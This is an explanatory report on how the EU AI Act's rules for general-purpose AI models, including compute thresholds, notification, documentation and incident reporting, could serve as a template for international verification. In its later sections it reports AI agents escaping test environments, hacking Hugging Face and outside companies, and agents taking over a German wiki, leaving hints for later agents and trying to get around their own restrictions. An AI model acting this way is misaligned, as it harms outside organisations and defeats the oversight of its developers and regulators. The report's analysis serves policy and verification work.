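# The EU AI Act's Rules for General-Purpose AI Models as a Template for International Verification

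## The EU regime and the job of a verification body

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns products, such as tools that screen job applicants, medical devices, and chatbots that must disclose that they are chatbots. Chapter V covers the large models on which companies build these products. Since 2 August 2026, a single regulator, the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from the developers of these models, test the models, restrict them on the EU market and fine the developers. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) describes the duties behind these powers as the first binding requirements anywhere for model documentation, safety evaluation and the assessment of systemic risk.

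An international agreement on AI would need someone to check that the parties kept to it. The EU is an obvious template because it already has staff, legal powers and written procedures for checking AI developers, but it is much less clear how much of its approach would work outside the EU.

### Models, providers and the regulator

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. EU law distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the finished product that takes inputs and produces outputs for a user. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. The distinction matters for enforcement because national authorities supervise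 most systems, while the Commission alone supervises models.

Providers have extra duties for an upper tier of general-purpose models, called models with systemic risk. A model falls into that tier mainly because of how much computing went into training it, though the Commission can also designate a model. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, and most duties in Chapter V depend on that event.

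The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes EU laws, negotiates trade agreements for the member states, and enforces some EU law itself, especially competition law. The AI Office, which does the daily work on general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. The Act's definition, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, makes the Office a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. So the institution that would fine an American developer also handles trade talks with the United States. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because a verifier that several states have to trust would normally be independent of any one government's other business.

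The European Commission can write to a company directly under the AI Act because the Act is a regulation, which is law in all 27 EU member states as soon as it applies. The EU's other main form of legislation, the directive, sets an aim, and each member state then passes its own law to reach it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for testing models and imposing fines, is also "directly applicable in all Member States". A company that disagrees with a Commission decision can take it to the Court of Justice of the European Union without going through a national ministry.

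Article 2(1)(a) also applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside Europe. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provision's current text.

Treaties usually bind the states that join them, and each state then has to impose the terms on its own companies. The EU can skip that step because its member states, over decades and by treaty, gave its institutions the power to make and enforce law inside their territories. A new international body would start without that power.

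### The four instruments and their dates

Chapter V and the related enforcement articles contain four main instruments. The table draws on provisions set out in a public guide to the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

| Instrument | Articles | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 51, 52 | A provider must tell the Commission, within two weeks, that a model meets or will meet the compute condition for the upper tier. |
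| Documentation | 53, 55, 91 | Providers keep technical documentation, and those in the upper tier also report serious incidents; the Commission may demand the documents and any other information it needs. |
| Evaluation | 92 | The Commission, or independent experts it appoints, may test a model to settle whether the provider complies or to investigate a systemic risk. |
| Sanctions | 93, 101 | The Commission may require corrective measures, including withdrawal from the market, and may fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |

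Providers may also follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission has said that if providers adhere to a code it judges adequate, it will focus on whether they keep to that code.

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to supervise and fine providers began only on 2 August 2026, so for the first year a breach carried no penalty. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the procedural rules for tests and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers they regulate. By early October the Commission had sent its first requests for information,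 a preliminary step that can lead to an investigation. Almost all the evidence on how the regime performs therefore comes from about two months of use.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. In Article 56 it rewrote one paragraph, which requires the Commission to assess whether a code of practice covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish its assessment.

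The Omnibus widened the AI Office's role by giving it sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both. The Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over those systems, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) mention on-site inspections, which are familiar from arms control, and periodic penalty payments. In the text, however, these powers belong to the supervision of systems. For a general-purpose model as such, the Commission's route is an evaluation under Article 92, which starts with a decision ordering the provider to give access.

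### What a verifier has to do

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying with an agreement. The idea comes mostly from arms control, where the parties have strong reasons to cheat and equally strong reasons to want proof that others are not cheating.

A verification body's work begins with declarations, in which each party reports its own activities. Suppose an agreement required developers to report every training run above a certain size, and one developer reported three. The verifier would have to check whether the three reports were true, for instance by comparing the stated amount of computing with the data centre's records, and whether there was a fourth run that nobody reported. People in the field call these two questions correctness and completeness. The verifier can check correctness by starting from a document and a site to visit, but to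 find an undeclared run it needs leads from tips, purchases, electricity use or other outside signs.

Somebody then has to judge the evidence, which is often ambiguous. A missing log, for example, may result from concealment or just bad record-keeping. The response to that judgment can range from a request for clarification to a penalty. Verifiers often assign measurement and decisions about punishment to different people.

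Two international organisations have done this work for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. States declare their material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they measure on site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It monitored its members as they destroyed their declared stockpiles, and it inspects chemical plants that could be used to make weapons. In both organisations, states make the declarations, even when a private company runs the plant, and a council of governments decides what to do about a suspected breach.

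The EU's instruments fit these tasks unevenly. Notification and documentation cover the receipt of declarations quite well. Requests for information and evaluations can test whether a provider told the truth. For the response, the EU has sanctions, which are stronger than what most international bodies have. A single institution, the Commission, collects the evidence, decides what it proves and sets the fine, subject to review by the courts.

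No instrument in the EU regime is mainly meant to find what a provider left out, but others can raise concerns. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and a company that builds on someone else's model can complain about its supplier. Both channels are useful, but a downstream company can complain only about a model it has already received, which excludes any model its developer has kept in-house.

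### Who says the Act can shape rules elsewhere, and who doubts it

The most prominent claim comes from Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, she argued that the AI Act puts Europe "in the position to shape global efforts" at regulation (quoted in The New Indian Express). She proposed inviting the leading AI laboratories to talks on slowing the development of self-improving models. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she also offered to work with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others" on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. The danger she dwelt on was hacking, and *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that the steps she announced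 against it "were partnerships and a meeting".

She claims that having a law in force gives a government standing in negotiations. That is plausible, but weaker than the claim that the law's enforcement mechanisms would work if several governments used them at once.

Prović made an earlier, more cautious version of this claim about the Code of Practice when it had just appeared, suggesting that it might become "an influential global template" or remain a regional experiment, depending on how firmly the EU implemented it. Prović's brief argues that, apart from its copyright chapter, the Code mostly gives legal weight to practices on which the G7, the UK, the US and the companies themselves had already converged. This differs from the "Brussels effect" that many people expect, in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because running two sets of practices costs more than running one. If Prović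 is right, the content of the rules should be easier to share than their enforcement. The brief discloses that Prović works at the AI Office, which is a reason for some caution, although this particular argument gives the EU little credit for originality.

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that some members of the European Parliament objected after the speech that most of the world's leading AI developers are outside Europe. An EU official told The New Indian Express anonymously that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. President Trump's opposition to regulating the sector makes international action harder still.

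Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, disagrees, saying that the Commission can act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. He calls the rules "fully fit for purpose". The disagreement matters to a verifier because, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out, recent incidents, including those with OpenAI's agents, happened during testing.

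Capacity is also a concern. The AI Office has around 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, warned that the ability to evaluate AI systems grows with experience at the frontier, so Europe needs its own technical expertise. Her view is in tension with the president's argument in the same speech that Europe can benefit from the leading models without developing them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which broadly favours strong AI rules, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible plan for dealing with a system that nobody can show is under human control.

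### Four questions for every step

The complaint about where developers are based concerns a regulator's reach, the one about dependence on American technology concerns its political will, and Lemke's concerns its skill. A regulator can have one of these and lack the others, so for any step in the EU regime that seems to work, it helps to ask what makes it work.

- Does it work because of legal authority over the company? Then a multilateral body could copy it only if its member states granted the body similar authority, or passed matching laws at home and enforced them.
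- Does it work because of the EU market? Market leverage is the power to obtain compliance by threatening to take away sales. A body that relied on it would need members whose markets developers could not afford to lose, and it would have little hold over a model that its developer never sells.
- Does it work because the home state allows it? The home state is the one in which a developer is established and whose law the developer must obey first. If its government can block a step, the step is only as reliable as that government's consent.
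- Does it work by technical method alone? Anyone can download a model with published weights and run a test on it, and the result does not depend on who holds a legal mandate. Methods like that carry over most easily.

Most verification steps depend on more than one kind of support, so it is useful to ask whether a step would still work if each were removed. The EU's attempt to test Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is a fair example. According to The New Indian Express, the testing took months to arrange following US export control orders. Those orders suggest that the missing support was the home state's. Missing legal authority may also explain part of the delay, since the Commission could not compel access until August 2026. But after that power had come into force, an anonymous EU official conceded that the same problem could arise again.

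## Deciding which developers and models must be declared

A verifier can only check the developers it knows about, so an agreement on AI needs a rule for who has to come forward. Under the AI Act, the rule depends on how general a model's abilities are, how much computing went into it, and whether someone has placed it on the EU market. A treaty could borrow the first two tests with some fixes. The market test has caused the sharpest legal dispute since enforcement began, because in 2026 several AI agents broke into outside organisations while their developers were still testing them.

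### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A company cannot easily tell whether its own model meets this definition, and the European Commission decided that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a numerical test instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

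The figure comes from a recital in the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) as general. The Commission looked at eight widely used models of roughly that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but changed it after dropping several models that universities and nonprofits had trained purely for research.

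The 10^23 FLOP criterion is only a first guess, and a model's capabilities override it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, while a broadly capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP falls within it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Compute is a good trigger for an early declaration, even if it measures danger poorly, because a developer has to plan its computing in advance to book the chips, before there is a model whose abilities anyone can test. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for ability.

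Each model's provider must also be identified, and the Commission's examples cover most arrangements. A company that commissions a model from a contractor and releases it is the provider, and so is a company that uploads its own model to somebody else's online repository. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. If a developer outside Europe supplies a model to another company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the developer is still the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. If it has excluded that market, the duties pass to the company that built the product, which may know very little about how the model was made.

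### The upper tier: notice, rebuttal and designation

The Act places a model in its upper tier, for models with systemic risk, if the model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It presumes that a model meets this test once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower criterion.

The provider then has to notify the Commission. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 52* allows at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can apply before training starts, because the Commission expects a developer to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. If a company books its chips in March for a run that it expects to take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the two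 weeks start in March, even if training does not begin until June. A developer whose estimate falls short of the threshold has to keep tracking its compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

The notice is short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated the estimate, including any approximations. Providers file it through an online platform called EU SEND. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the platform also accepts incident reports and safety documents.

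A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture and size. Promising safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain. The provider must keep meeting the upper tier's duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the tier, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its evidence was wrong or incomplete.

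The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier by its own decision if it learns that the provider should have notified it of the model, and the provider then risks a fine. It may also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Among these criteria, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, mentions evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A formal alert from the scientific panel can start this process. A provider that disagrees with an Annex XIII designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

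This discretion makes up for some of the crudeness of the compute threshold, but it would be much harder to give to an international body. If the body placed a company's model in the upper tier even though it was under the threshold, that company's government would see this as a decision about the country. Rebuttals would cause the same problem, because every exemption for one state's developer would lead another state to demand one. A treaty could avoid many of these disputes by requiring every developer above the threshold to declare, without exemptions, and leaving arguments about risk to a later stage. Declaring is a small burden for a developer compared with the duties that might follow.

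### Checking the number: a worked example

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute, and anyone with the right figures can repeat them.

The first method works from the model's architecture. For standard "dense" large language models, in which every parameter helps process every token, the formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations used in training, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter that each token takes on the forward pass through the network, plus about four more on the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter.

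Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method works from the hardware. Its formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak that the chips achieved on average. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

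C = 10^4 × 2.6 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware figure is about 14% below the architecture figure, well within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows. The two estimates are therefore consistent, and both put the model just over the threshold.

How much this agreement is worth depends on where the numbers came from. Parameters and tokens come from the developer's own training records. Chips and hours could come from whoever runs the data centre. If two organisations with separate records arrive at matching figures, a false declaration would require both to lie, and to lie consistently. If the developer supplies all the numbers, agreement shows only that its story is coherent. Utilisation is the easiest number to bend, because an outsider can count chips and days but needs detailed logs to know how hard the chips worked. With the other three inputs fixed, the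 answer moves like this:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 39% | 1.0 × 10^25 | Just |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, but a developer that wanted to stay out of the upper tier could plausibly claim 35%.

Disagreement between the two figures is more informative. If the hardware figure is far higher, the chips appear to have done work that the declared run does not explain. The cause may be innocent, such as failed experiments or idle time that the utilisation figure missed. The developer may also have trained on more data than it declared, or trained a second model. If the architecture figure is far higher, some of the training may have happened on other chips, perhaps at an undeclared site. The formula may also not fit the model. Many recent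 models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token, so putting the full parameter count into the formula overstates the compute.

The comparison can also help a little in checking whether a developer has declared all its runs. If a data centre's records show 10,000 chips busy for 90 days, and the developer has declared only one 30-day run, the other 60 days need explaining. The comparison cannot reveal runs in data centres that the verifier does not know about.

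The EU regime does not set up this cross-check. A provider chooses its own method and reports one figure, and the Act requires nobody outside the company to supply the other. A cloud business that rents out 10,000 chips for a month, for example, does not have to notify the AI Office under Chapter V. This may be tolerable for an ordinary regulator, since a company that lies to it risks a fine. A body verifying a treaty would need the second source much more, because a government might help its own developer lie.

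The 30% margin creates a smaller problem that is easy to fix. The Commission applies the margin to the reported figure, so a developer that honestly estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that really takes 1.2 × 10^25 is within tolerance but stays out of the upper tier. To catch every run that reaches 10^25 FLOP, even when developers underestimate within the margin, an agreement would have to set the declaration threshold at about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP (10^25 divided by 1.3).

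### When another company changes the model

Companies often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Commission does not want each of them to become a provider, so a company becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For the model in the example, that would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for an upper-tier model is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original was in the upper tier, the modified model is too, and its new provider has to notify the Commission.

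The threshold is relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model. A fixed threshold would cover routine work on large models but miss drastic changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the relative threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking.

The one-third rule is weak for safety purposes because it assumes that a modification matters in proportion to its compute, and some of the most worrying modifications take little compute. The Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers that once a developer has released a model openly, others can more easily circumvent or remove its safeguards. Removing a model's refusals to help with weapons would take far less than a third of its training compute. Successive modifications can also each stay below the threshold. If four companies in turn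 each used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the example model, they would together double the compute behind it, and none of them would become a provider. A treaty concerned with dangerous capabilities would do better to count the total compute behind a model, whoever used it, but this would work only if each company passed its figure on to the next.

### What the threshold misses

**Undeclared models.** The Commission can designate an undeclared model once it learns of it. But complaints from downstream companies, press reports and surprisingly good benchmark results reveal only models that are already visible. The AI Office often talks to developers. The Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them now that it has formal powers. Dialogue works with companies that are willing to talk, but a company that has told the AI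 Office about three models is unlikely to mention a fourth that it has chosen to hide.

As training becomes more efficient, developers can get the same ability out of less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do. The Commission can change the threshold, and add benchmarks alongside it, by a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers the law gives it. It is harder to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Act ties the upper tier to the most advanced models of the day, so as leading developers use more compute for each run, the threshold ought to rise to keep singling them out. If the worry is instead that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold ought to fall, because the dangerous level of ability stays fixed and takes less compute to reach every year. An international agreement would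 have to settle which of these purposes its threshold served. A rising threshold would also stop covering models like those once at the frontier just as more actors became able to build them.

After pre-training, developers improve a model with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The Commission wants the total to include this compute if it contributes to the model's capabilities, along with the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data that the developer later discarded. The formula 6 × P × D will miss much of this compute because it covers only the tokens that the developer counted as training tokens. The hardware method captures more of it, provided the developer includes the weeks after pre-training.

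Some exclusions matter more, such as the one for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The provider of the smaller model need not count the compute that trained the larger one. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, keep it in-house, and release a small, capable model distilled from it with a modest compute total. The Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly enough that it might treat both as one model when the same company makes them, but that argument is not available when a different company makes the smaller model. Training compute also excludes the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, although letting a model work longer on a problem can improve the result.

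When the Act was new, the threshold caught very few models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, cited the Commission's view that the threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. The number is certainly higher now, but it is uncertain by how much. The Commission's 30-odd requests for information can't be used to count upper-tier models, because they also covered matters such as copyright that concern both tiers. The proper source is the list of upper-tier models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, although it may leave out confidential information. Outside estimates depend on guesses about chips, training days and utilisation, and the table above shows the results.

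The threshold has moved far from its original role. A developer with 100,000 of the chips in the example, also at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

### Agents that left their tests, and whether the Act reaches them

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies in a similar test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

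OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI did not report another incident, from May. By October the AI Office was investigating both companies, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In the first round of requests, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

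Commission representatives have given different answers about whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing.

The Commission's guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run and require providers of upper-tier models to assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle. The Commission likewise told Soares in September that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a developer that never considered whether its agents could escape is in breach even if none escapes.

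Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman quoted in The New Indian Express, made action during testing conditional on a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a narrower position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer with poor containment does not break the rules if its model happens not to get out and affect the EU market.

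The Act's wording more plainly supports the Commission's critics. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market". The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes from these two provisions that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The four members of the European Parliament who complained of gaps in the law read it the same way. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", centred on when something goes on sale. But he sees no clear consensus, and said that using these powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive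 questions".

The Commission also has textual arguments. Article 52 requires providers to give notice before a model is finished, which would be pointless if the Act did not cover unfinished models. Article 55 requires upper-tier providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models, as well as from their use. In its 2025 questions and answers, the Commission quotes the research exemption but argues that these duties still cover models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market".

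Those words probably limit the Commission's case. The Act's duties fall on providers, who by definition place their models on the market. Applying the duties during the development of a model intended for sale is reasonably consistent with that definition. But a model that its developer never intends to sell has no provider under the Act, so the duties bind nobody. The legal position therefore depends on the developer's intention, which an outsider can hardly check and which the developer can change at any time.

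Two points favour the Commission. The exemption covers activity before release, so it gives little help to a company running a cybersecurity test on a model it already sells in Europe. In-house use also counts as placing on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a company depends on the model to deliver something to its customers or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its public products might be covered, though no court has yet decided such a case.

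A court may well side with the Commission on the Hugging Face incident, because an intrusion into someone else's systems is hard to call mere research. That ruling would settle who pays after a model escapes, but it would do much less to help anyone learn about the model beforehand.

### The rule a treaty would need

A verification body could not rely on a duty to declare that begins when a model is sold. An agreement on AI would probably be meant to cover the most capable models, and developers may hold those back for months or never release them. The duty would have to apply to training and fall on whoever carries it out, whether or not they plan to release anything. There would be no research exemption for runs above the threshold. The Act's exclusion of military AI would leave the same gap, which would be harder to close when the party under inspection is a state.

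The United States has had such a rule. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain powerful models to report their development plans to the Department of Commerce, as Smith and colleagues describe. Its initial threshold was 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and developers had to report even before selling a model. The order shows that a home state can write this rule, but President Trump's later revocation shows how quickly a state can drop it.

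The timing would need to change as well. The EU's two-week notice period starts when the developer knows that it will cross the threshold. That suits a training run planned months ahead, but the three-day run described earlier could be over before the notice was due. A treaty could require notice a fixed period before training starts, say 30 days, and a second notice if later training unexpectedly takes a model over the threshold. Developers would object to declaring runs that they might cancel, but this objection is weak because the Commission already expects an estimate before the run begins. Governments would object to revealing their companies' plans to rivals. That objection is serious, and a treaty might have to meet it by keeping the declarations confidential, or by asking at first only for a run's size, date and location.

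The operators of large data centres would also have to make declarations, separately from the developers who rent their chips, because the comparison in the worked example is of little use without a second source. This is the largest addition to the EU model. A verifier in any country could already use the formulas without legal authority or market power. But to get honest numbers for them, a treaty would depend on each member state to require its own developers and data centres to report.

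## Collecting documents and incident reports, and checking them

A verifier learns from a declaration that a model exists and roughly how much computing went into it. The AI Office depends on documents that the provider writes about itself for almost everything else, such as how the provider built the model, which dangers it looked for and what has gone wrong since. The AI Act and the Code of Practice specify in detail what those documents must contain and when they are due, but the Office has few ways to detect false statements in them and even fewer to detect omissions.

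### What a provider writes, and who reads it

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write documents for the AI Office, for companies that build on the model, and for the public.

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation that a provider must keep for the AI Office. The provider describes the model's tasks, architecture, number of parameters, release date and licence. It explains how it trained the model, why it made its main design choices, and where the data came from. It also gives the training compute in FLOP, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. For a model with systemic risk, it adds the results of evaluations and an account of any red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The provider keeps the documentation up to date and hands it over only when the Office asks.

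Companies that build on the model get a less detailed version under Annex XII. It covers what the model can do, how to integrate it, how much text it can take in at once, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider may protect its trade secrets. Companies building on OpenAI's models can request the documentation through its web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. Providers that sign the Code keep old versions of their documentation and generally answer requests within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip both documents unless the model is in the upper tier.

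Providers must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The Commission issued a template for it in July 2025 (IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, 2025). Seven months after the duty began, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only a few summaries to assess, mostly from open-source developers. It graded five, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. The summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI project, got top marks throughout. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries.

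Anyone can notice when a public summary is missing, but not when one of the other documents is. Checking whether a published summary is accurate is much harder, because a summary can get a good grade for detail even if the developer deliberately left out a dataset.

Providers of models with systemic risk also have to assess and reduce those risks, and the Code specifies the documents that show they have done so. A signatory first adopts a company-wide Safety and Security Framework, which sets out the risks the company will look for and the thresholds at which it will act. It then writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, covering the risk assessment and the safeguards. According to Prović, the company sends this report to the AI Office when it releases the model or shortly afterwards. Customers may therefore already be using a model when the Office reads about its risks.

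The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they may keep those records in different places and compile them when the Office asks. This saves work, but it lets a company see what the Office has requested before choosing what to include. The public sees only summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

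### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of upper-tier models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines in days, which depend on the type of harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
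| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. Even without proof, the provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, probably because an intruder may still be active, while it can take time to connect a death with something a model wrote.

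The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the steps the provider has taken in response and those it recommends to the authorities. While the incident is unresolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The provider keeps all these records for at least five years.

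The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a provider that lacks some facts records them as missing. The Commission also expects providers to track relevant information before any incident, because they can easily lose or overwrite it before they notice one. These are sensible choices, since a company that feared incriminating itself or waited for all the facts would report late.

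Wei and Heim (2025) found that only China and the EU had mandatory AI incident reporting in July 2025. Their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not. Under the Code, such near misses do not trigger a report, and a provider mentions them only as part of the background to a serious incident.

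An AI agent that gets out of its test environment and damages nothing therefore has no clear reporting deadline, although a verifier would very much want to know about it. In one such case, between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, which stored results there and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that nobody had shown measurable harm, so it was unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any.

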